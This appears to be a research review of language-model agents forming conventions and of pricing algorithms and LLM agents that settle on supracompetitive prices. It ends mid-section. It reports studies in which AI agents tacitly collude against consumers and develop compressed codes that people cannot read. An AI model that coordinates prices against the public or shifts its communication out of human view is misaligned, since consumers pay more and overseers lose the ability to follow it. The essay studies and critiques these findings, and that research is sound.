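Language-model agents already share a language, so researchers often ask whether they can form new conventions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game, an older model of how a group settles on a word. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents from a group of 24 each pick one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five interactions but no information that it is part of a group.

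With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by the fifteenth round. The four models were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, all now several generations old.

Copies of one model can also agree without interacting. When the agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent preferred A before any interaction. If each copy has a 90 per cent chance of choosing A, two copies that have never interacted will match at least 81 per cent of the time. Flint Ashery and colleagues therefore also tested cases where agents had no initial preference. With only the letters Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time on their first turn, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By their third turn the figure was 56.3 per cent, and the groups went on to favour M.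 The preference came from how the agents responded to mixed histories, so testing single agents with no history would not have revealed it.

The agents also responded to one another. Once a group had settled on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. This resembles the intervention Lowe and colleagues recommend, because the researchers controlled what some agents sent and watched whether the rest changed. With enough of these committed agents, the others switched. The share required ranged from 2 per cent of the group for one model and letter to 67 per cent for another.

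*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports one run of the same kind, in which six committed agents among 24 overturned a convention within 162 interactions. It also compares language models with the classical naming game, in which agents follow simple rules and typically need 2,076 interactions to agree. The language models that reached agreement did so between two and 28 times faster. They may have made better use of their history or shared a preference from the start, and we can't tell which from speed alone.

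The naming game shows that agents can agree on a word, but they have no information to convey with it, since no agent knows anything that its partner doesn't. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces live language models with tables of the choices that four models make for every possible memory, which makes it possible to run much larger groups.

### Whether the models already knew the answer

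Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be reproducing material about such games from their training data. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a choice that had worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted how the whole group would behave. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that nobody can tell by watching the agents play whether their conventions arose spontaneously or were reproduced from published research.

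In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that the models had misunderstood the situation. When asked, every model they tested described itself as playing with a single partner. A player with a single partner should keep the first letter that works, but if everyone in a group did this, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. They also pointed out that committed minorities could not overturn a convention if the agents were following a script, and that Llama 3.1 groups sometimes abandoned one letter for another without outside pressure.

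The game with two letters supports them. On their second turn, Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a letter that had matched and switched after a mismatch. This rule can't produce a consensus by itself, because when a Q player meets an M player and both switch, the pair still has one of each, and a match changes nothing. Agreement must therefore depend on how the agents weigh longer or mixed histories, which a model is unlikely to have read about.

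The objection still matters for conclusions about how conventions could arise among people or programs with no prior exposure to them, but it matters much less for conclusions about language models in use. Researchers interested in the origins of language can still train networks from scratch. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), for example, a population of networks trained this way converges on a shared code in a referential game.

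### Codes built on a language the agents already have

Recent studies have also put language models into referential games. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, had two copies of GPT-5.4 mini communicate about eight objects that differed in colour, shape and size. The listener chose among four of them, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The best pairs, which had private notebooks and 25 possible messages, succeeded 87 per cent of the time in the last 50 of 200 rounds.

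The agents certainly passed information to each other, but they mostly made lists with an arbitrary code for each object. The best pairs averaged about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means that similar objects always get similar messages. The prompt also told the speaker to develop consistent conventions, reuse codes and give different objects different codes. The result shows that the model can follow these instructions with a partner, which is less surprising than if it had invented the idea of a code.

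Copies of one model may also tend towards the same code. To avoid this, *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) paired models from different companies, with GLM-5 as the speaker and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the listener. The objects were strings of four letters, and each message had twelve symbols, each one of two kinds. The models didn't change, but an optimiser repeatedly rewrote each one's prompt based on its results.

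The pair identified 91 per cent of objects they had not seen before, choosing from eight candidates each time. Random guessing would give 12.5 per cent, but Anand and colleagues also calculated a stricter baseline of 59 per cent. A listener could reach this score just by noticing that part of a message repeats, which often rules out candidates even if the listener doesn't know what any part means.

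However, the same third model, Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote both prompts. Working in separate jobs that shared no data, it wrote the same code into each prompt, numbering the eight letters in order and converting the numbers to binary. The agents may therefore have agreed partly because one model chose the code for both. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was only 45 per cent when the agents had no record of earlier rounds during optimisation. Using a different model to rewrite each prompt would be a cleaner test.

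In a harder game, where no code could give each letter its own part of the message, the same method scored 11 per cent, against a baseline of 6 per cent. When the researchers gave the listener the speaker's rule in words, it scored 97 per cent, so it could use the code but had not managed to work it out from the messages. With further changes to the method, some runs succeeded and others failed.

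*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) uses a task closer to real work. One agent sees the symptoms of a sick alien, and another has the list of treatments, which changes every round. Neither can succeed alone. The researchers ran the task 120 times with GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They limited messages to either 150 or 2,000 characters a round, and in half the runs they let the agents discuss their performance between rounds at any length.

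With the tight limit and the discussions, the agents developed compressed codes that people couldn't read. A measure of how unpredictable the messages were to a model of English rose from about 320 in runs with neither to 1,700 in runs with both. The discussions were necessary, so these codes resemble the shorthand that colleagues agree on more than a language that grows out of use alone. But agents that joined later could still learn the codes just from the messages and actions, and so could weaker models that had failed to develop their own.

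## Simple pricing programs that settle on high prices

Sellers can keep prices high without any agreement if each expects the others to answer a price cut with cuts of their own. Economists call this tacit collusion. Dorner (2021) explains in *Algorithmic collusion* that American courts rarely punish it because they look for evidence of an agreement, usually in the form of communication. If pricing programs learned to collude tacitly, consumers could pay more even though nobody had broken the law.

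Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that pairs of Q-learners learn to set high prices by trial and error, without exchanging messages. Critics have since argued that the high prices are a mistake rather than collusion, that they would collapse against an unfamiliar rival, and that no sensible firm would use such a program.

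### Two programs and fifteen prices

In the simulated market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Both set their prices at the same moment each period, and firm 1 then sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and μ, which is 1/4, reflects how different the products are. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither. Economists call this logit demand and often use it to describe real industries.

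If the firms met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47, and each firm would earn 0.2229. Any price above that is supracompetitive. The firms would earn most between them at the monopoly price of about 1.93, with 0.3375 each. But a firm whose rival charges 1.93 does best in that period by charging about 1.66, which earns it about 0.412. If the rival then charged the competitive price for ever, as Grim would, the condition from the repeated prisoner's dilemma would apply:

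δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.3375) / (0.412 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

The programs' δ is 0.95, so monopoly pricing can be an equilibrium in this market, as can competitive pricing.

Each program picks from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It stores only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 225 possible states and 3,375 estimates to learn. At first it picks prices at random. The chance of a random price in period t is e^(−βt), so exploration lasts longer when β is smaller. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 values of β with 100 values of the learning rate α, and ran each of the 10,000 combinations 1,000 times. They treated a run as finished when neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods, which happened in nearly all runs.

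They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (π̄ − πN) / (πM − πN)

π̄ is the average profit per firm at the end of a run, πN is the profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, and πM is the profit at the monopoly price. A gain of 0 means competitive profits and a gain of 1 means full monopoly profits. Average gains across the grid of α and β ranged from 70 to 90 per cent. At the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the average was 85 per cent, or a profit of about 0.32 per firm. They then changed the market at this setting, one feature at a time.

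| Change to the market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| One firm's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Demand shifts randomly | 80% with small shifts, 70% with larger ones |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |

The gain stays well above zero in every row, though every row uses the same kind of learner.

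Related markets give similar but not identical results. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), firms take turns setting prices, and their programs can reach collusive equilibria when they have few prices to choose from. With more prices, the programs increasingly end in cycles in which the two firms' prices differ but stay above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues studied programs that can't fully observe what their rivals do. Given enough time, these programs also learned to collude, and they started price wars when they observed low prices.

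### Retaliation after a price cut

High prices alone don't show that programs are colluding. Two programs might both charge 1.78 just because neither has discovered that undercutting the other would raise its profit. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, call high prices collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments gives each firm a reason to keep its price up.

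To look for such a scheme, the researchers took pairs of programs that had settled, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both return to their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13 per cent, to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and in more than 95 per cent of all cases at the main setting it did not raise that profit.

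The programs never learned grim trigger, the strategy of answering any price cut with low prices forever. Both try random prices while they learn, so one would soon have undercut the other by accident and left both stuck at low prices.

Calvano and colleagues also calculated each program's best reply to its partner's final strategy. In 50.5 per cent of runs at the main setting, both programs were playing a best reply at the prices they had settled on, so the pair was in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Across all runs, the programs fell short of the best reply by only 0.2 per cent on average.

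A short-sighted program has little to lose from future punishment, so it should compete. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85 to 16 per cent. Much of that 16 per cent could come from the list of prices. The nearest available prices to the competitive 1.473 are 1.466 and 1.505, and two firms that both chose 1.505 would show a gain of nearly 12 per cent. Programs without memory, which can't punish anyone, also priced almost competitively. As δ falls below 0.35, the gain rises again slightly, which doesn't fit the theory. Calvano and colleagues think this happens because δ also affects how fast the programs learn.

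These tests are better evidence of collusion than the price cuts that followed a forced deviation. Dorner distinguishes punishment that lowers the punisher's own profit from a price cut that is simply the most profitable reply. The retaliation at 1.78 seems to be the second kind. Both programs charge about 1.54 in the period after the forced cut, and the demand formula gives a slightly lower price, about 1.51, as the most profitable for that period alone. Ordinary competition could produce this drop in price, but it does not explain why the programs return to 1.78 and stay there, since undercutting at that price would raise a firm's profit by about a tenth for one period.

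### A century of hourly prices

At the midpoint of the grid, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is 97 years at one price an hour, or 590 days at one a minute. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, assumed 30 changes an hour, the most that Amazon's software for sellers allowed, and calculated that settling would take more than three years.

Learning is slow because a program revises only one of its 3,375 estimates each period and its rival's behaviour keeps changing as long as the rival explores. At the midpoint value of β, 0.00001, each program still sets about one price in seven at random after 200,000 periods.

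Calvano and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and left open the problem of how long learning takes. They pointed out that profits start to rise long before learning ends, and that other algorithms learn faster. In 2023, Calvano and colleagues cited work by Frick on actor-critic programs, which learn a pricing rule directly while also estimating its value. These programs also learned to collude without supervision, and did so much faster than Q-learners.

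The delay makes these runs poor evidence about shops that change their prices a few times a day, but it doesn't weaken the claim that Q-learners can learn to collude on their own.

### Meeting a stranger

A firm could avoid the delay by training its program in a simulation before using it. But it wouldn't have its competitor's program to train against, so its own program would face an unfamiliar one in the market. Calvano and colleagues simulated this by giving new partners to programs that had already settled. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20. The programs kept revising their estimates, though without random exploration, and the gain recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

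In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) ran a harsher test. They trained pairs of Q-learners in a very similar market with 20 prices and eight levels of production cost. The pairs took more than two million periods on average to settle. Their collusion index, the same measure as the profit gain, averaged between 0.70 and 0.87 depending on the cost. The researchers then stopped all learning and paired each program with one it had not trained with, which had learned in an identical market. Average profits fell to the competitive level and stayed there however long the new pairs played.

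When programs faced a rival whose cost differed from their training partner's, the index fell by 72 per cent on average, from about 0.80 to 0.22. Surprisingly, the drop was largest when the costs were equal or nearly equal. Where the index stayed higher, it was mainly because the lower-cost firm made large profits, an imbalance that the average does not show.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning the programs had learned responses that suited only their training partners. They show two pairs that had settled on the same high price but returned to it in different ways after a price cut. If we put one program from each pair together, their responses may never lead back to the high price. Cope and Schoots's agents had the same trouble with unfamiliar partners after memorising private codes.

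Two changes to the experiment altered the result. In the first, Eschenbaum and colleagues let the programs go on learning. Profits with strangers were above the competitive level from the start and eventually became high again, but the return to high profits took so long that the researchers doubt it could happen in a real market. In the second, each program saw only its own last price. In markets with higher costs, these programs also learned to charge high prices, and they kept charging them with strangers as well as with their training partners. Further learning then made the outcome worse for the firms.

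This second result may not be collusion, because a program that can't see its rival's price can't respond to its rival's price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* describes how high prices can be stable anyway. A program may learn to punish its own price cuts by following them with a period of low prices, whatever the rival does. An authority that checked only whether a program uses rivals' prices would miss this.

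The same paper proposes a different check, retraining one program while leaving its rival unchanged. The retrained program learns to exploit the rival if the two were colluding, but not otherwise. Calvano and colleagues had also suggested that authorities demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the industry, which nobody can do with a human manager.

Eschenbaum and colleagues' experiments refute the claim that a program that learned to collude in training will collude with any rival, but not the narrower claim that Q-learners can collude with partners they trained with. The researchers found that separately trained programs can still collude if they have enough time to learn together, or if their designs are so simple that their strategies are compatible. They therefore advise authorities to look for firms that coordinate the design of their pricing programs.

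### High prices by mistake

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that pricing programs settled on prices well above cost even where collusion could not be the reason. As Calvano and colleagues describe their work, the products were identical, and the programs either had no memory or maximized only current profit, so the only equilibrium was to charge roughly what the product cost to make.

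Suppose, for example, that a product costs 1, customers will pay up to 2, and the cheaper firm gets all the sales, while firms with equal prices share them. Two short-sighted programs both charge 1.8 and earn 0.4 each. Either could earn 0.7 by charging 1.7. But if a program last tried 1.7 when its rival was also charging 1.7, it earned only 0.35, and its profit estimate for that price may still be 0.35. If it always picks the price with the highest estimated profit, it will never try 1.7 again.

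The problem is that an ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate for the price it charged, which Asker and colleagues call asynchronous updating. A synchronous program also calculates what it would have earned at every other price, so its estimates would reflect the missed 0.7. Asker and colleagues found that synchronous programs priced more competitively.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed mathematically how a similar failure can arise in a prisoner's dilemma. Programs without memory should learn to defect, since they can't punish or reward each other. But when exploration is limited, they can alternate between cooperating and defecting. A program's estimate of the value of defecting changes faster than its estimate for cooperating, and the two can end up staying equal as they change. With more exploration or neutral starting estimates, the programs learn to defect.

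Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021) that Asker and colleagues' programs explored in an unusual way. Each program started with estimates that were far too high. Whenever it tried a price, the result was disappointing, so it lowered its estimate for that price and moved on to another. The program therefore tried every price early on but stopped exploring once its estimates had come down, even though its rival may still have been changing.

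In their 2023 version, Calvano and colleagues compared the two kinds of exploration in the market with identical products. Programs without memory that explored at random settled at a price of about 1.07, the lowest available above cost, while those that started with inflated estimates settled far higher. The same difference appeared when the programs had memory but little patience (δ close to 0). In neither case did the programs with inflated estimates punish price cuts. Programs that explored at random and had both memory and patience earned over 80 per cent of monopoly profits and did punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine when punishment holds prices up, and spurious when prices stay high because firms are missing a chance to earn more.

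This answers the objection for their own programs, but it also means that anyone who observes high prices among Q-learners has to find out how the programs explored before calling the result collusion.

The sources disagree about whether synchronous programs collude. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, report that these programs arrive at competitive prices, and infer that a little more intelligence is enough to prevent high prices. Calvano and colleagues write that genuine collusion still emerged in Asker and colleagues' experiments where it was feasible. They also point out that a synchronous program needs information about demand to calculate what other prices would have earned, so it no longer learns purely from its own experience.

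According to den Boer and colleagues, Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute some of the apparent collusion to insufficient exploration, and doubt that a forced price cut lasting one period can reveal a punishment scheme. In a later theoretical analysis, Lambin argues that prices rise because the programs learn at the same time, and that the punishment is also spurious.

The results across Calvano and colleagues' grid suggest that insufficient exploration does not fully explain the high prices. If it did, more exploration should have lowered them. Instead, the programs played equilibrium strategies more often when they explored more, and the profit gain tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and α was low, although too much exploration or too low an α reduced it.

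Studies of more sophisticated programs disagree. Den Boer and colleagues report a finding by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov that greater sophistication led programs back to competitive prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) concludes instead that slightly more complex programs, which also learn to model other agents' behaviour, can overcome common doubts about collusion in real markets.

### Two prices and sixteen strategies

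With 15 prices, a program has far too many possible strategies to list. Den Boer and colleagues therefore reduced the market to two prices, the competitive 1.473 and the monopoly 1.925. The two-price market is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 0.3679, R = 0.3375, P = 0.2229 and S = 0.1180. A program that remembers one period has 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could check all 256 pairs. At most three pairs are equilibria: both programs always defect, both play Grim, or both play Pavlov.

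In 1,000 runs with δ at 0.95, 41 per cent ended with both programs playing Pavlov, 2.4 per cent with both playing Grim and 3.6 per cent with both always defecting. The other 53 per cent did not end in an equilibrium. Both programs charged the monopoly price in about 75 per cent of the final periods, so a good part of the high pricing did not come from collusive equilibria.

Den Boer and colleagues conclude that Q-learners do not systematically learn to collude, but by "systematically" they mean in every run, which is a demanding standard. Their results also depend on how quickly exploration decays. When it decayed ten times more slowly, 54 per cent of runs ended in one of the two collusive equilibria, and when it decayed a hundred times faster, only 1 per cent did.

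They also constructed a counterexample to the test with forced price cuts. Firms A and B both charge the high price unless A alone charged the low price in the previous period. If A is forced to cut its price once, both firms charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. With δ at 0.95, A loses by the cut. This is the pattern that Calvano and colleagues describe as punishment. But these strategies are not in equilibrium, because B could undercut A forever and A would never respond.

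The pattern doesn't prove that two programs are in a collusive equilibrium, but Calvano and colleagues had checked for equilibrium separately. In the half of their runs that passed, the average profit gain was 85 per cent. Prices that high can be a firm's best reply only if undercutting would lose it more profit later than it gains now, which is what economists mean by collusion. Den Boer and colleagues' objection is stronger for the other half, where the programs came close to a best reply but didn't reach it.

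They also object to average price paths, because an average can look like punishment and recovery even when many individual runs look different. Calvano and colleagues did report the spread between runs. At the main setting, only 28 per cent of runs ended with both firms charging the same constant price, while 37 per cent ended with the two firms charging different constant prices and the rest ended in cycles. Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, also warns that averages hide a variety of prices and cycles in a market where Q-learners take turns.

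### Whether a firm would gain

The profit gain measures what firms earn after the programs have settled. Den Boer and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because a firm with a discount factor δ of 0.95 puts almost no value on profits that far in the future. They calculate that profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total discounted value. In the first 165 periods, the programs set nearly all their prices at random.

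Random pricing is profitable in this market because most of the 15 available prices are above the competitive one. Two firms that price at random earn 0.2799 each, compared with 0.2229 in the one-shot equilibrium. If the available prices were centred on the competitive price, they would earn about 0.172. Any early profit therefore comes from the experimenters' choice of prices, and den Boer and colleagues see no obvious reason why two firms would choose that set of prices unless they already intended to charge high ones.

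The objection about time is weaker if a firm discounts future profits less heavily than its program does. At an interest rate of 3.7 per cent a year, profits that begin after 590 days are worth about 94 per cent of their face value, while those that begin after 97 years are worth about 3 per cent. A firm that changed its prices every minute might therefore think collusion worth waiting for, even though its program's δ of 0.95 gives those profits no weight. Setting the program's own δ very close to 1 isn't a simple remedy, because collusive equilibria in the two-price market disappeared as δ approached 1, even when the programs explored for longer.

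Den Boer and colleagues also asked whether a rival would want to use Q-learning at all. They matched it with Exp3, a well-known method that chooses prices at random but favours those that have earned more so far. With δ at 0.9999, a firm's discounted profits were as follows, on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level:

| | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
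| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever program its rival uses, but both firms earn more if both use Q-learning than if both use Exp3, so the choice of program is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Because firms can replace their software, they may face this dilemma repeatedly, and the threat of switching to Exp3 could in principle keep both on Q-learning. But that would require the managers to collude, and the worry was that programs would collude without them. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang) also treats the firms' choice of algorithm as a game, because earlier evidence often assumed that programs learn for a long time and that firms use the same settings.

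In the published 2026 version of their paper, den Boer and colleagues argue that for the programs to collude, competing firms must commit to the same algorithm, start it at the same moment, and give it the same settings and list of prices. They argue that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement. They see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing programs, except where firms use them to carry out a cartel agreement or write them in order to collude.

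Calvano and colleagues' experiments support only some of the items on that list. The profit gain stayed well above 70 per cent with several other sets of starting estimates, and remained high when the firms had different costs. But both firms always used Q-learning and started together, and Calvano and colleagues named competition between different kinds of algorithm as an open problem. Their result therefore supports a claim only about firms that use the same kind of learner and let it run for a very long time.

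Such a match could arise without a cartel if competing firms buy their pricing software from the same supplier, a case Eschenbaum and colleagues mention, or ask the same language model what to charge.

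## Language models that set prices

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed 97 years' worth of hourly prices to settle. Language models need no training in the market, because they have already learned from text about prices, rivals and profits. In the experiments below, pairs of them reached high prices within 300 periods, or twelve and a half days at one price an hour, so the objection that learning takes too long does not apply to them. But three other doubts about the Q-learning results also apply to language models. Critics questioned whether fear of retaliation holds prices up, whether the prices would survive a different kind of rival, and whether a firm would gain by using such a program.

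### One market and two prompts

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each period, each firm's agent gets a prompt with its production cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and the results of up to 100 earlier periods, including the rival's prices. GPT-4 keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it writes its plans and insights into two files, which the next prompt includes. The prompt omits the demand formula and the fact that the rival is a program, and it doesn't suggest cooperating. The agents can't exchange messages.

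Fish and colleagues had first tested five models as monopolists. GPT-4 found the best price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. The main result therefore concerns a model that the researchers had chosen because it prices well without competitors.

The experiment compared two prompts, both of which make long-run profit the top priority. The first, which I will call the profit prompt, adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the undercutting prompt, allows risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Each prompt was tested in 21 runs of 300 periods, and the reported prices are averages over the last 50 periods.

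Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, they averaged 1.69, and the firms' profits were a little over halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The profit prompt led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above 1.93, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt didn't give the agents any new information, since agents with the profit prompt also answered yes all 20 times when asked whether pricing below the competitor usually sells more.

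The prompt's wording mattered even more in an auction where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Each agent's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the prompt stressed the savings from low bids, but 0.6 per cent, close to the competitive outcome of zero, when it stressed the better chance of winning with high bids.

Fish and colleagues also tried a version of the undercutting prompt in which earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only slightly, from 1.689 to 1.685. This is consistent with the theory of repeated games, because a preference for earlier profit is compatible with any discount factor δ below 1, and monopoly pricing in this market requires a δ of at least about 0.39. In February 2026 they repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79.

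*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reran the experiment with the same prompts and files but a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again produced higher prices than the undercutting prompt. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs with the profit prompt and 29 per cent of runs with the undercutting prompt, where the average price was below that level. The prompt's wording therefore affected prices in another company's model too, but the finding that both prompts lead to high prices did not hold.

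### Why the agents avoid price cuts

GPT-4's plans contain 88,419 sentences, only 239 of which mention a price war. Of these, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with the price it sets, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the text in an agent's plans affects its price. They reset finished runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting, emptied its insights file, and let it choose a price again. On average, the new price was 0.039 higher than the original after a sentence about avoiding price wars and 0.038 lower after one about undercutting. Emptying the insights file may have also affected prices, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them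 in opposite directions.

An agent's written plans therefore influence its price, but the effect is modest, since 0.039 is less than a tenth of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers also chose the sentences, so the test doesn't measure how much worries about price wars affect prices when agents write their own plans.

If retaliation holds prices up, an agent should answer a rival's price cut with a cut of its own. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, a rival's price lower by 0.10 went with a price about 0.01 lower in the next period. About half of any change in an agent's own price also carried over to the period after. If the rival kept its price down, these estimates imply that the response would build up to about a fifth of the cut:

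0.103 / (1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.20

Such a mild response wouldn't deter a firm from cutting its price. Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price and earn 0.3375 each, and then one cuts its price to 1.66. The other would lower its price only to about 1.87, and the first firm would earn about 0.39 every period. With the undercutting prompt, the estimated response was weaker still. These estimates are averages over the price changes that happened to occur, so they may hide sharper reactions to large cuts. But they are much weaker evidence of punishment than Calvano and colleagues got by forcing Q-learners to cut their prices and checking for equilibrium.

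Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" to mean that learning algorithms set prices above the competitive level without humans designing them to. Their agents clearly meet that definition, but so would programs that keep prices high by mistake, a case Calvano and colleagues call "spurious collusion."

### Unequal patience and unequal data

In most of these experiments, both firms use the same model with the same instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked what happens when the firms differ, and began with a theory of two sellers who play Grim and so never forgive a price cut. The high price lasts only if both sellers meet the condition on δ from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement, however patient the other is. Keppo and colleagues then suppose that a seller notices a rival's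 price cut only with probability ρ. An unnoticed cut brings no punishment, so the rival needs more patience to resist the temptation:

δ ≥ (T − R) / [ (T − R) + ρ(R − P) ]

With the payoffs of den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, the required δ is 0.21 if the seller notices every price cut, 0.35 if it notices half of them, and 0.73 if it notices one in ten. The theory therefore predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in patience or in data.

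The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in the same market with all prices available. The prompt included a discount factor of 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. Keppo and colleagues made the data unequal by hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents. They ran each pairing ten times.

| Pair | Average price | Above the competitive price |
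|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient agent and short-sighted agent | 1.62 | 10% |
| One agent can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% |
| Two short-sighted agents | 1.47 | About 0% |

Prices fell in both cases where the theory predicted they would, but the theory can't explain the size of either fall. A short-sighted seller should bring the price down to the competitive level, but it stayed 10 per cent higher. With unequal data, the theory would still allow full collusion. At a δ of 0.95, the high price can last as long as the poorly informed seller notices more than about one price cut in 70, and this agent could see its own sales, which fall whenever its rival undercuts it. Keppo and colleagues claim only that the effects go in the direction the theory predicts, and even that depends partly on how we measure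 collusion.

Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, five runs each. Two patient agents charged an average price of 2.31. The average was 2.09 when one agent lacked data, and 2.00 when one was short-sighted. Keppo and colleagues see the same pattern here, because differences between the agents again lowered the price. But all three prices are above the monopoly price, so a lower price brings more profit. Two firms that both charged 2.31 would earn about 0.24 each, hardly more than the 0.22 they would earn by competing. At 2.00 they would earn about 0.33 each, almost as much as they would at the monopoly price. Unequal patience therefore made the GPT-5-mini agents' collusion more successful when measured by profit, even though it lowered their prices.

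Keppo and colleagues say they can't identify how the agents arrive at high prices. The models may reason their way there or reproduce something from their training data, and the reasons they write down are only suggestive. The researchers argue that this doesn't matter for policy, because high prices harm consumers whatever the cause. That is a good answer for this particular market, but a less satisfactory one for predicting prices in another market, because the prediction depends on whether the unknown cause is present there too.

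### How many sellers, and which rivals

Keppo and colleagues report that, with more patient sellers, prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level for three, 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. They conclude that collusion becomes fragile as sellers are added and does not emerge with five.

All these percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, although the competitive price is lower with more sellers. The table instead compares each result with the competitive and monopoly prices that the demand formula gives for that number of sellers.

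| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, perhaps partly because it was a round number. Four sellers set prices about as far above the competitive price as two did. Even five sellers charged 15 per cent above it, and that figure is probably too low because Keppo and colleagues report the lowest closing price, rather than the average, for runs that never settled. Prices fell from three sellers to five, and agreement took longer to reach, but the results don't show that five sellers compete.

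The same way of reporting affects Keppo and colleagues' test of a language model against a trained Q-learner. The two never settled within 1,000 periods. The lower of their closing prices averaged 1.51 when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 when it kept learning. Keppo and colleagues conclude that mixing algorithms disrupts collusion entirely, yet they describe collusion as weakened between the two language models with unequal data, which also charged 1.58. The Q-learner clearly made prices unstable, but it didn't always make them low.

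### What the agent sees

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a market in which it should be especially hard to keep prices up. Two firms sell identical goods that cost 0.10 each to make, and customers pay up to 0.36. The cheaper firm gets every sale, and the firms share the sales if their prices are equal. They choose from 21 possible prices, in steps of 0.013.

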